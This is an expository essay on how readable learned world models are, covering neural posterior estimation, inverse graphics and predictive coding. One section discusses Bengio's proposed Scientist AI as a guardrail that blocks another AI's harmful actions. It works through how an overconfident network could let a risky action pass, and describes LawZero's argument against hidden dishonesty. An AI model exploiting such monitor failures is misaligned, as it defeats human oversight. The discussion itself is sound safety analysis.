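Here *x* is the data, *z* the latent variables and *q* the network's approximate posterior. *L* is the average of log[P(x, z) / q(z | x)] over values of *z* drawn from *q*. The network's error is KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from the exact posterior. KL is never negative, so *L* is a lower bound on log P(x). *L* is also the negative of the variational free energy. Training raises *L*, which can mean a better model, a smaller error or both. Researchers usually can't directly tell which, because computing KL requires the exact posterior.

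In 2017 Tuan Anh Le and colleagues introduced inference compilation, which applies amortized inference to probabilistic programs. They run a finished program many times and train a network on the results to propose which random choices led to a given output. They then use the program to weight the proposals. As in DreamCoder, the network guides the search without changing the program.

### Correcting an overconfident network

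Suppose a recognition network for the pavement model overestimates how often rain is the cause. The network's outputs below are hypothetical, but the exact posterior and the joint probabilities follow from the earlier tables.

| Cause of the wet pavement | Exact posterior | Network's answer | Joint probability with a wet pavement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 53% | 90% | 0.288 | 0.32 |
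| Sprinkler only | 32% | 8% | 0.176 | 2.2 |
| Both | 15% | 2% | 0.080 | 4.0 |

The network outputs a 92% chance of rain, but the correct probability is 68%. In the equation above, log P(x) is −0.609, *L* is −0.935 and the KL term is 0.326.

Importance sampling corrects the error by drawing combinations from the network's answer and weighting each one:

weight = joint probability under the model / probability under the network

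Computing the joint probability takes only a few table entries and no large sum. In 1,000 draws, we would expect 900 with rain only, 80 with the sprinkler only and 20 with both. Multiplying these counts by their weights gives 288, 176 and 80, so rain, alone or with the sprinkler, accounts for 368 out of 544, or 68%. Because the weights are so unequal, the 1,000 draws are only about as informative as 370 draws from the exact posterior. This sample efficiency of 37% indicates how good the network's answer was.

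The correction also lets people repair the model without retraining the network. Suppose we delete the arrow from rain to wetness, to represent Pearl's example of a tent over the pavement. The network's output for the chance of rain is still 92%, but the weight for "rain only" becomes 0 and the weight for "both" becomes 3.2. The corrected chance of rain is 27%, which is right for the new model, and the efficiency falls to 10%.

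However, high efficiency doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the network has to treat rain and sprinkler as independent, a common simplification. Unless it gives one of them a probability of 100%, it also gives some probability to a wet pavement with neither cause, which the model rules out. The answer with the highest *L* is then that it certainly rained, with a 22% chance that the sprinkler was on too. Every draw has the same weight, so the efficiency is 100%. But the "corrected" chance of rain is also 100%, because the network never proposes the sprinkler alone and importance sampling can't restore an explanation that is never proposed.

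### Checked answers about black holes

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applies this correction to signals from colliding black holes. The model has 15 latent variables with physical meanings, such as the masses of the black holes and their distance from Earth. The neural network, DINGO, was trained on simulated signals and usually gives a first answer for a real signal in under a minute.

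They analysed 42 collisions, typically with 100,000 draws each. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one physical model of the signal, so a typical analysis was equivalent to about 11,000 exact draws. With a more computationally demanding model, it was 4.4%. Correcting one event with that second model took about 10 hours, and they say standard samplers would need months. For one event on which DINGO's first answer was visibly inaccurate, the corrected answer agreed almost perfectly with a standard sampler's.

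The researchers could also detect bad inputs from the efficiency, which fell to about 0.001% for a burst of detector noise with no signal and to about 0.01% for data they had altered to mislead the network.

DINGO's training reduces the risk of missing an explanation, because it heavily penalizes the network for giving almost no probability to the true values. Trained this way, even the pavement network that treats the causes as independent would give 68% for rain and 47% for the sprinkler. Its proposals would sometimes include a wet pavement with neither cause, but these would get zero weight. Dax and colleagues say that DINGO still occasionally gives too little probability to extreme values. It also handled the phase of the wave poorly, so they calculated the phase from the physical model instead.

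Astronomers are still developing such tools, including *BilbyFlow* (2026). In this case, the network hides how the system found its answer, but nobody has to understand the network's parameters to justify a conclusion about a black hole's mass, because anyone with the physical model can recompute the importance weight of every draw.

### When the model can't check each answer

Importance sampling requires a model that can compute the probability of the data for any proposed values, and many scientific simulators can't do this. For example, an epidemic simulator can generate an outbreak, but finding the probability of that exact outbreak would mean adding up the probabilities of all the ways the infection could have spread to produce it.

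Researchers can still test how reliable the network is on average. They repeatedly choose values, simulate data from them and use the network to compute a region that should contain the true values, say, 95% of the time. If the regions contain them only 80% of the time, the network is overconfident. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) reports this test on seven problems, ranging from queues to black holes, using 1,024 to 131,072 training simulations. Every method tested, neural or not, was overconfident on at least one problem.

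Averaging the posteriors of five networks reduced overconfidence but didn't always eliminate it. Amortized methods tended to produce more conservative posteriors than methods that fit a posterior to one observation at a time. Testing them also took much less processor time, around 200 days per method compared with 2,800, because a trained network can process thousands of test cases without retraining. Amortization therefore makes it easier to check a system for overconfidence, even though it adds unreadable weights.

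A network can do well on average and still give bad answers in particular cases. One that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass the test. Hermans and colleagues also assumed that their simulators described the world correctly. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a follow-up to their work, argues that perfect posteriors are unattainable and that researchers should focus on avoiding overconfidence. An overconfident estimate can rule out the true value, whereas an overly cautious one fails to rule out some false values.

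### When the network shapes the model

Variational autoencoders learn the model and the recognition network together, so the model can adapt to the network's limitations. Cremer and colleagues divided the KL term into two parts to study this. The approximation gap is the error that remains after finding the best answer of the permitted form for each image separately. The amortization gap is the extra error from using one network for all images. The table gives average gaps, in natural-log units, for networks that had to treat the latent variables as independent.

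| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Colour photographs, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 |

For digits, the total of 2.77 means the bound understates an image's probability by a factor of about 16. The amortization gap grew fastest as the images became harder. A larger network reduced this gap on the training images but overfitted, which made inference on new images less accurate. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes another remedy, which is to refine the network's answer separately for each data point.

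The approximation gap for digits is small partly because of the model itself. When Cremer and colleagues trained a digit model with a more flexible recognition network, the best answer that treated the latent variables as independent was off by 24.6, compared with 1.43 for the model trained with the simpler network. The latter model had evidently learned latent variables that suited its network. Anyone interpreting those variables would therefore be learning partly about a shortcut in the inference method.

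A variational autoencoder also uses a neural network to turn latent variables into images, so a variable's meaning depends on how that network changes the image when the variable's value changes. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system with the same problem. The system explains observations with short programs, in which each instruction is a learned code that a neural network carries out. It can turn every intermediate state into a full reconstruction, so a reader can see what an instruction does in an example. But unlike DreamCoder's functions, the codes aren't defined in terms of familiar operations, so a reader can't work out from the program what a code will do in a new situation.

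In the bat-and-ball game JAXbounce, a neural network measures the positions of the ball and bat from each image, and the agent uses these measurements to estimate a readable state. The agent's model doesn't describe how a ball produces an image, so it can check the measurements only against the positions it expected. Kaul and colleagues trained the network with mild noise and tested it with stronger noise. In the hardest scenario with 32-by-32 images, the agent caught the ball in 67% of 30 trials when the image was clean and in 12% when 5% of the pixels were corrupted. The model's explicit estimate of measurement noise was far too low in these tests, but a person could have looked it up and changed it without understanding the network.

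### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to combine explicit theories with neural inference on a much larger scale. Their proposed Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One neural network, the world model, would generate theories as pieces of a causal graph. Each piece would contain statements about the world and specify which ones directly cause which others. Another network, the inference machine, would train partly on data simulated from these theories and estimate the probability of any statement given others. Developers could use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they are too likely to cause harm.

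The proposal relies on the theories being much simpler than drawing conclusions from them. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, while playing well takes a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues expect that the theories will tend to be interpretable, like those of human science. A person could also ask for a summary of the reasons behind an answer and then question each reason in more depth. Because the variables would be statements, they would already be described in words, but readers would still have to check that the words were accurate. Readers also couldn't see why the world model proposes some theories and overlooks others.

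According to its designers, the training objective has only one best solution, the correct probabilities, which the network should approach as computing power increases. This guarantee applies only as computing power grows without bound, so it doesn't establish how wrong a network of a given size will be. The designers acknowledge that finite computation could allow unexpected behaviour, and that to their knowledge nobody had yet tried these algorithms at the scale of frontier AI.

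Answers would also be harder to check than they are for black holes. A theory usually covers only some aspects of the world, so computing how well it explains the data means summing over all the possibilities for what it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference network could estimate this sum too. The network would then influence which theories the system believes, and they expect it to favour theories that make inference easier. They compare this to chemists using approximations because nobody can calculate the behaviour of large molecules directly from quantum physics. But the digit model adapted to its recognition network in a similar way, and the system could give a true theory too little weight because the network handles it badly.

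Overconfidence would be especially dangerous in a guardrail. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of causing harm under one interpretation of a safety instruction, and a 0.1% chance otherwise. If there is a 10% chance that people meant the dangerous interpretation, the overall risk is about 6%. If the network gives that interpretation only a 1% chance, it would estimate the risk at about 0.7%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action.

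Bengio has also not explicitly defined the intended scope of the theories, according to *AI and World Models* (2026), which infers that he means to include people's social and mental lives. If so, the comparison with Go is weak and Byrnes's objection would apply, because no page of rules covers that many everyday facts and exceptions.

Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero has since published a mathematical argument for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the system would learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and that training would never reward it for the real-world effects of its answers. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty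 across many answers, and this training would give the system no incentive to learn such dishonesty. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Separate code that people can audit would handle actions such as searching. The argument addresses honesty and incentives, but not whether people could follow a trained system's theories.

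### Testing the network and its explanations

Probabilistic circuits would be useful for testing recognition networks because even very large circuits give exact answers. Researchers could train a network on data simulated from a circuit and compare its posteriors with the exact ones, focusing on rare observations and on unlikely explanations with serious consequences. Scientist AI would need one network that works for many theories, so researchers should also train a network on some circuits and test it on others. If the network's overconfidence increased with the size of the circuit, good results on small models would give little reason to trust it on large ones.

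A further experiment could test whether the answers really come from the explicit theories. Researchers would change one theory, as with the tent over the pavement, and use a slow but reliable method to compute how the answers should change. They would then retrain the inference network and check whether its answers and explanations changed accordingly. Outside readers could try to predict the new answers from the theories alone. They should also try to spot networks with a planted bias, with one group seeing the theories and another seeing only the system's written explanations.

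## Whether learning can replace the hand-built renderer

The agent in JAXbounce lacks a renderer, a program that turns a description of a scene, such as its shapes, positions and lighting, into a picture. Inverse graphics is the reverse task of recovering the description from a picture. When people write the renderer, they decide what each number in the description means, so a reader can look up where the system places a cup. People set fewer of these meanings as the machine learns more of the renderer and its objects.

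### A cup behind a box

The usual method is analysis by synthesis. The system proposes a scene, renders it, compares the result with the observed image, and keeps or rejects the proposal. It then revises the scene and tries again.

The comparison uses a likelihood, the probability of the observed image given the scene. For colour images, Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues (2015), in *Picture*, treat the difference between each rendered and observed pixel as noise from a bell curve centred on zero. A depth camera instead measures how far away the surface is at each pixel, which gives a cloud of points in space. Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), in *3DP3*, score such a cloud with

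P(observed points | scene) = ∏ᵢ [C / B + (1 − C) × nᵢ / (K × V)]

Here *nᵢ* is the number of rendered points within a distance *r* of observed point *i*, and *V* is the volume of a sphere of radius *r*. *K* is the total number of rendered points, *B* is the volume of the whole scene, and *C* is the share of observed points expected to be stray. The first term prevents a single bad measurement from ruling out a correct scene.

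In an invented example, a box stands on a table and there may also be a cup. The table of numbers gives the probability of each scene before we see an image, then that probability multiplied by the relative likelihood of each of two possible images.

| Scene | Before looking | Image shows only the box | Image also shows one point where a handle would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cup | 70% | 70 | 70 |
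| Cup completely behind the box | 6% | 6 | 6 |
| Cup behind the box, handle sticking out | 1% | about 0 | 478 |
| Cup in plain view | 23% | about 0 | about 0 |

A completely hidden cup renders the same as no cup, so the first image can't distinguish the two. But it nearly rules out a visible cup, which lowers the chance that there is any cup from 30% to 6/76, about 8%. For the second image, suppose *C* is 0.2, *B* is a million cubic centimetres, *K* is 10,000 and *r* is 1 cm. If five rendered handle points lie near the observed one, the expression in brackets is 478 times larger than for a stray point, and the chance of a cup rises to 87%.

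Suppose the system's current scene has no cup, and it proposes adding one completely behind the box. If it is equally likely to propose the reverse change, it accepts with a probability equal to the new scene's weight divided by the old one's, capped at 1, which here is 6/70, or about 9%. With the second image, it would always accept a cup whose handle sticks out. After many such steps, the share of time it spends in each scene matches the posterior. Gothoskar and colleagues report a proof of concept in which their system infers a completely hidden object.

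### Models with most of their parts supplied

Picture, a probabilistic programming language for describing scenes, was used to reconstruct faces, human poses and roughly symmetrical objects such as vases. On about 50 images of people, many of them sitting and partly hidden, the pose program was more accurate on average than a trained detector, provided that it allowed the knees to bend only in natural ways. Most of its failures involved the arms.

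A physics engine extends the same idea to predicting what happens next. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) asked 13 people whether each of 60 towers of blocks would fall. Its model shifted the blocks slightly at random, added small random forces, simulated the result many times and averaged the share of blocks that fell. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's. The correlation fell to 0.64 when the model used the blocks' true positions and no randomness. For example, both people and the noisy model expected one delicately balanced tower to fall, although it would have stood.

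The match suggests that people could often foresee this model's answer just by looking at the tower. They would find it harder to foresee the exact version's answers, even though its variables have the same names. A machine with better physical intuition than ours could therefore surprise us even if its world model were fully labelled. The match doesn't prove that people run simulations in their heads. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that sufficiently general rules might do equally well.

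3DP3 estimates the position and orientation of household objects from a colour and depth image. In a test on 2,949 real images, it revised the estimates of a neural network called DenseFusion. The table gives the share of images in which the estimate was accurate to within 0.5 cm, measured as an average distance between surfaces.

| Object | DenseFusion | 3DP3 without contacts | Full 3DP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
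| Bowl | 50% | 87% | 93% |
| Scissors | 20% | 69% | 75% |
| Large clamp | 25% | 64% | 68% |
| Mug | 92% | 89% | 89% |
| Tuna can | 91% | 80% | 81% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing renders with the image. The rest comes from a rule that objects often lie flat on one another, which lets the system use a box's pixels to correct its estimate of the clamp on top. A reader can see this reasoning in the scene graph, which records which objects rest on which. In one image, the graph shows one clamp lying flat on a box and represents another as not supported by any object.

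On harder, simulated images, 3DP3 did not use DenseFusion's estimates. It did much better than DenseFusion with a single object on a table, but when another object partly hid the target, it was more accurate for only three of the five objects. It also runs about 20 times slower.

People supplied most of what gives these models their meaning:

| Model | What people supplied | What the machine learned |
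|---|---|---|
| Picture, faces | Renderer, noise model, and a face model built from laser scans | Fast proposals, from about 100,000 simulated faces |
| Picture, poses | Renderer, noise model, jointed body mesh and limits on the joints | Fast proposals, from about 500,000 simulated bodies |
| Battaglia and colleagues' model | Physics engine, and the true shapes and positions of the blocks | Nothing; the researchers fitted a few noise settings |
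| 3DP3 | Renderer, noise model, camera settings, contact rules, and the number and types of objects | Object shapes |

The comparison between the rendered and observed images can be partly unreadable. Picture's face program compares both pixels and features computed by a neural network, so a reader may not be able to tell why one face scored better than another.

### What stays readable as the machine learns more

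Shape is the easiest part of the renderer to replace with learning. 3DP3 divides the space around an object into small cubes, called voxels, and starts with a 50% chance that each one is filled. A depth image shows that the voxels between the camera and the surface are empty and that those at the surface are filled, but it gives no information about those behind the surface. After five images, a person can inspect the learned shape and see which parts are still uncertain. However, the training scenes must contain only that object, and a person must tell the system its type, such as "mug". The system represents the mug's handle only as a group of filled voxels.

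A system can also learn to recognize scenes without human labels if the engine stays fixed. *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) infers properties such as mass and friction from real videos by running a physics engine. *Learning to See Physics via Visual De-animation* (Wu, Lu and colleagues) trains a recognizer without human annotations and combines it with physics and graphics engines. Nobody has to label an object's mass in a video, because the number the engine uses as mass already has that meaning.

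That source of meaning disappears when a neural network replaces the hand-built renderer. In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) train a variational autoencoder that describes an image of a face with 200 numbers. They reserve one number each for the face's horizontal angle, its vertical angle and the direction of the light.

The training procedure keeps these numbers in their roles by using batches in which only one thing changes, such as 20 views of the same face turning sideways. It replaces every number except the one reserved for that change with its average over the batch, so only the reserved number can account for the differences. The network never receives the actual angles. After training, changing one number turns the face or moves the light. An identical network trained without this procedure did much worse at turning faces.

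The model has three named variables and 197 unnamed ones that jointly describe everything else about a face, including identity and expression. The variable for horizontal angle jumps when a face looks straight ahead. In a version trained on chairs, only rotation is named among the 200 variables. For some new chairs, changing the rotation variable produces only a few distinct views instead of a smooth rotation. The names come from how the researchers sorted the images, and ordinary video isn't sorted that way.

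Gaussian splats, which Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues introduced in 2023, return to explicit geometry but don't represent objects. A splat is a translucent, coloured blob with a position, size, orientation and opacity. A fixed formula projects the splats onto the image and blends them, and an optimizer adjusts them until the renders match photographs taken from known camera positions. Every number has a clear meaning, and a person can delete all the splats in one corner of a room. But a scene may need a million splats, and none is labelled as part of a cup, so someone who wants to move the cup must first work out which splats belong to it. The basic method also has no physics, so removing the table under the cup would leave the cup in mid-air.

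More recent systems learn how a three-dimensional scene changes. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker et al., 2026) presents PERSIST, a neural world model for a game similar to Minecraft. PERSIST tracks a 48 × 48 × 48 grid of voxels around the player, labelled as water, stone, air and so on. One network predicts how the grid will change, and another predicts how the camera will move. A fixed calculation projects the grid onto the screen, and a third network adds texture, lighting and other details.

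Most neural video models keep only recent frames in memory, so they can lose what is behind the player. PERSIST's videos stayed much closer to real gameplay than those of Oasis, one such model. Over 600 frames, PERSIST scored 148 and Oasis scored 875 on a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones.

People can pause PERSIST, inspect the grid, add a tree or change the terrain, and let it continue. These edits have the expected effect on the video, which is good evidence that the labels are accurate, though Garcin and colleagues show selected examples and not a success rate. The grid also changes where the player isn't looking. In one example, a cave fills with water out of sight, and in another, water flows onto the player from outside their view. Someone who checked the grid could have seen that water coming, but not why it would flow that way, because the rules of motion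 are in the network's weights.

The labels come from the game engine, which recorded the true grid throughout 460 hours of play. Garcin and colleagues suggest training on ordinary video by using other neural networks to estimate the three-dimensional scene. These estimates could provide shapes, but a real kitchen has no predefined list of block types.

### Writing the renderer once

One could avoid this problem by keeping the hand-built renderer. Light and gravity work the same way in a kitchen as on a street, so every system could use the same renderer and physics engine. That would limit the work of writing them and of naming variables, since position, mass and friction would mean the same thing everywhere. Picture supports this argument, because its three tasks share most of their code.

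The argument is much weaker for the objects themselves. Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that covering the full range of scenes people understand will require flexible libraries for generating them. Machines could build part of such a library. At five images per object, 3DP3 would need only 150,000 images to learn 30,000 shapes. But each shape would describe one particular rigid mug rather than mugs in general, and the method doesn't cover coats, smoke or cats. The engine in the tower experiments handles only rigid objects, although Battaglia and colleagues note that more sophisticated engines can simulate soft objects and fluids. Even 3DP3's model of rigid objects lets them pass through one another. Sharing an engine therefore limits the work of describing light and motion, but not the work of describing everything that can appear in a scene.

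### Scenes that look the same

Suppose a video shows a man handing banknotes to an official. He might be paying a fee or a bribe. If both descriptions produce the same movements, they render identically and give the video the same likelihood, just as a hidden cup and a missing one do. Whether the payment is a bribe depends on the man's intention, the law and what the two people said to each other.

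An explicit model could include these things. It might describe how an intention leads to an action, which the renderer would then turn into pixels. But the renderer gives a fixed meaning only to the last part of this chain. Somebody would still have to define "bribe" or work out which learned variable corresponds to it. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that physical simulation may help explain word meanings, and they cite work on how language describes forces. This is plausible for "push" and "support", but "mortgage" has no characteristic shape or motion. Many of the concepts an overseer cares about most, such as consent, deception and manipulation, are closer to "mortgage" in this respect.

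### Learning the objects from raw video

Even for physical things, none of these systems learns a readable library of objects from raw video. Gothoskar and colleagues describe learning new objects from short videos of cluttered scenes as ongoing work. In a decisive test, a system would have to determine what the objects are from ordinary video, without being given object names, counts, voxel grids, camera positions or a ready-made object library. It could still use a shared renderer.

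People who had not seen the training videos would then look at each learned object from several sides, name it and describe how its parts move. They would also make specific edits, such as removing a mug's handle, making a box heavier or locking a door. After each edit, the researchers would run the model and check whether the intended change occurred and everything else stayed the same. Locking the door is the most informative edit because a locked door may look exactly like an unlocked one, so people could make the change only by finding the part of the model that represents the lock.

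If readers could make such edits reliably in a large library, people would not need to choose the parts of learned models of physical scenes in advance. If the edits worked only on models trained with a game engine's labels, the readability would have come from the labels. If readers could move and reshape objects but not change how the objects work, learning would have replaced the hand-built shapes, but people would still have to write the mechanisms they want to read.

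## Whether a brain-scale predictive-coding model could be read

People can picture a cup from the other side, even though nobody wrote a renderer for the brain. Predictive coding is an influential theory of how the cortex might learn to do this. In this theory, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and only the prediction errors pass upward. The theory matters for readability because it gives every unit in the network a specific role, and because Byrnes expects an AGI to learn its world model much as the cortex does.

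### One update in a two-layer network

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the best-known version in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999). In a network with two layers above the image, prediction units hold the activities r₁ and r₂, and error units compute what the predictions missed:

e₀ = image − U₁r₁

e₁ = r₁ − U₂r₂

The weights U₁ turn the first layer's activity into a predicted image, and U₂ turns the second layer's activity into a prediction of the first layer's. The network reduces the total squared error, E = ½e₀² + ½e₁². (Rao and Ballard also weight each error by its reliability, allow a non-linear prediction and penalize large activities and weights.) With step sizes *a* and *b*, the changes for single numbers are:

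change in r₁ = a × (U₁e₀ − e₁)

change in r₂ = a × U₂e₁

change in U₁ = b × e₀ × r₁

change in U₂ = b × e₁ × r₂

The first layer's activity has to both predict the image below and match the prediction from the layer above. Each weight changes according to only the error and the activity at its two ends, so no signal has to cross the whole network at once.

Suppose the image is a single pixel with brightness 1, U₁ is 0.5, U₂ is 0.8, r₂ is 1 and r₁ is 0.8. The second layer predicts the first perfectly, so e₁ is 0. The first layer predicts a brightness of 0.4, so e₀ is 0.6 and E is 0.18. With *a* = 0.5, r₁ rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 to 0.95, and r₂ stays at 1. The first layer now predicts the image better, but its activity is further from the second layer's prediction, so e₀ falls to 0.525 and e₁ rises to 0.15. E falls to about 0.149. With *b* = 0.1, U₁ then rises to about 0.55 and U₂ to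 0.815, which lowers E to about 0.123. In practice, the activities take many steps before the weights change.

### Weights that look like pictures

Rao and Ballard trained a small network on patches of natural photographs. Each first-layer unit had one weight per pixel, so they could print its weights as a picture of what the unit predicted. Many of these pictures showed edges or bars at a particular angle, which are easy to name.

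They could also explain the error units. Some responded strongly to a short bar but weakly to one that continued beyond their patch. The second layer covers a larger area, and since lines in photographs usually continue, it predicts the long bar well and leaves little error. Physiologists had found cells in the visual cortex that behave this way.

The model was readable because it was small and its lowest layer predicted pixels, which people can look at. But a unit many layers up predicts the activity of units that have no names. One can still trace its effect down to the pixels, but in a non-linear network that effect depends on the other units' activity.

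### When the updates match backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error by passing that error back through the layers. We can compare it directly with predictive coding in the two-layer example if we hold r₂ at 1 and treat the pixel as the output. The table gives each method's weight changes once the activities have settled, before multiplying by the step size.

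| Weight | Predictive coding, pixel fixed at 1 | Predictive coding, pixel pulled weakly towards 1 | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.499 | 0.476 | 0.480 |
| U₂ | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.300 |

In the middle column, the output can move and the target pulls on it with a strength of 0.01. The resulting changes, divided by 0.01, nearly match those from backpropagation, and the match becomes exact as the strength approaches zero. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) uses this kind of weak pull.

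Predictive coding also approximates backpropagation in networks much wider than they are deep, or if the predictions stay fixed while the errors settle, according to earlier work described in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026). Seely and Gould's own method gives each layer a running total of its past errors, which feeds back into the layer's activity. In the example, r₁ would return to 0.8 and the total would settle at 0.30 in size, exactly backpropagation's value for U₂. They prove that the match is exact for linear networks if the process is stable, but have no such proof for non-linear ones. A mismatch isn't always a fault, since letting activities settle first can help a network learn from fewer examples, according to evidence they cite.

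When predictive coding matches backpropagation, a reader can interpret an error unit's activity as a measure of how a small change in its layer would affect the final error. But the weights are then nearly the same as those backpropagation would have produced, and they also lack labels for what they represent.

The error units may be inactive when someone uses the network. Kerjan and colleagues' network classifies an image in a single forward pass, with every error at zero, so reading the trained network means reading an ordinary convolutional network. In Rao and Ballard's version, which predicts the image itself, errors remain after training and show which parts of the image the network did not predict.

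In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) show how informative prediction errors can be. In an earlier experiment, macaques learned which face follows which. When experimenters then changed the first face of a pair, errors in a lower visual area faded if only the viewing angle was unexpected but persisted if the person was unexpected. The first two layers of Gütlin and colleagues' network showed the same pattern after training on similar sequences. Evidently, information about identity in the higher layers was shaping the errors in the lower ones. The researchers could infer this without working out what any single weight represented, but only because they had designed the sequences and knew which expectation each one violated.

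### How far the method scales

Depth has been the main obstacle, because the error weakens as it spreads back from the output and the early layers hardly learn. Kerjan and colleagues report that Luca Pinchetti and colleagues reached about 41% accuracy in 2024 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, and that Chang Qi and colleagues reached 55% in 2025.

In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues rescaled the terms of the energy and trained networks of more than 100 layers, but on the much easier MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. *SpatialPC* (Prada, Matsumoto and Mali, 2026) compared this method with others in 128-layer networks with 64 units per layer. After one pass through MNIST, the rescaling method reached 75.0% accuracy, backpropagation reached 91.5%, and ordinary predictive coding reached 9.8%, no better than guessing. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi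 and Ororbia, 2026) added direct connections that carry the output error to selected layers, and also trained networks of up to 128 layers on these two datasets.

The table compares some results from 2026 with backpropagation.

| Network | Data | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary method (Seely and Gould) | CIFAR-10 | 55.9% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-18, with running totals | CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 90.4% |
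| ResNet-18, ordinary method | Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 44.9% |
| ResNet-18, with running totals | Tiny ImageNet | 19.7% | 44.9% |
| Grid of 256 states (Prada and colleagues) | Fashion-MNIST | 88.1% | 88.0% (128-layer chain) |
| 10 layers (Kerjan and colleagues) | ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 66.2% | 67.7% |

Kerjan and colleagues' result is the most impressive, and they believe it is the first for predictive coding on full-size ImageNet. The 12% for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet is far below the 41% from 2024, so results depend heavily on architecture and training method.

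Some changes that improve performance also make the network harder to follow. Prada and colleagues arrange the computation on a flat grid with shortcuts between neighbours. With 65,536 states, the longest path has 65,535 steps, yet the output is never more than 258 steps away. This suits a physical object like the cortex, where signals take time to travel. But a reader has to consider many routes instead of one chain of layers, and Prada and colleagues leave open which routes a trained network uses.

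Gütlin and colleagues had a similar result with the subtraction in Rao and Ballard's error units. They compared their networks with human brain scans by checking whether the same pairs of photographs produced similar activity in both. Their main version, which learns from prediction errors but doesn't subtract predictions from the upward signal, beat two standard vision networks in 7 of 14 comparisons and lost none. The versions that subtract lost 21 of 28 and won 2. Subtraction makes it easy to say what the upward signal means, but it seems to remove information that higher layers need. Two systems can group photographs in the same way without anyone knowing what their units stand for, so even the main version's close match to the brain doesn't make its units readable.

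The main version's uncertainty is also hard to look up, because the network has no entries that hold probabilities, unlike a hand-built active-inference model, which stores them in arrays. The researchers instead run the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measure how much its predictions vary. The predictions varied more when the next image was less predictable.

In *From pixels to planning* (2024), Karl Friston and colleagues described renormalising generative models, which use tables of discrete states instead of layers of continuous activity. The models divide an image into small blocks and give each distinct pattern a state. The next level groups neighbouring blocks and gives each combination of their states a new state, and higher levels can represent sequences in the same way. A reader can turn any state back into the picture or clip it represents, which is an advantage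 over a weight matrix. However, the states have no names, and the number of combinations grows as the surroundings become more varied. The demonstrations covered handwritten digits, short videos, sounds and simple arcade games.

*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference with a Temporally Hierarchical World Model* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) describes an active-inference robot that relies on neural networks. Its designers made some hidden states change slowly and others quickly, but a reader has to work out what each state represents. The robot's learned actions are easier to name because people can watch it move a ball from a dish to a pan.

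### The distance to the cortex

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. A common estimate for the human cortex is 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), about 14 million times as many. This comparison is rough because a synapse is not equivalent to a weight. GPT-3 was thousands of times larger than a ResNet-18, so hardware isn't what keeps predictive-coding networks small.

Naming neurons instead of synapses would reduce the work, but not by enough. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and at one minute each, naming them would take one person about 133,000 years of full-time work. A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Byrnes's argument about unlabelled parameters therefore applies to a cortex-sized model even if we know exactly how it learns.

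### When the wiring is already known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

In one test, they disabled the transistors one at a time. This made no difference for about 45% of the transistors and stopped all three games for about 44%. The rest affected only some of the games, because they perform small, general operations that not every game needs. Someone who saw only the test results might wrongly conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". They also found patterns in the activity using other standard analyses, but these did not reveal how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

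Engineers understand the 6502 because they know about registers, instructions and the other ideas behind its design. The study is therefore evidence that wiring and recordings aren't enough without the right concepts, not that such systems are impossible to understand. Predictive coding, if correct, would supply some of those concepts for the cortex, such as which units predict and which report errors. It would help less with working out what those units represent. Similarly, someone who knows how a 6502 executes instructions still has to read the game's code to find out what happens when Mario touches a barrel.

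In 2025 the MICrONS project published a far larger wiring map, covering about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. It also published recordings from about 75,000 neurons, made while the mouse watched videos. Researchers found that neurons with similar visual preferences are more likely to connect, and that some inhibitory cells are very selective about which cells they connect to.

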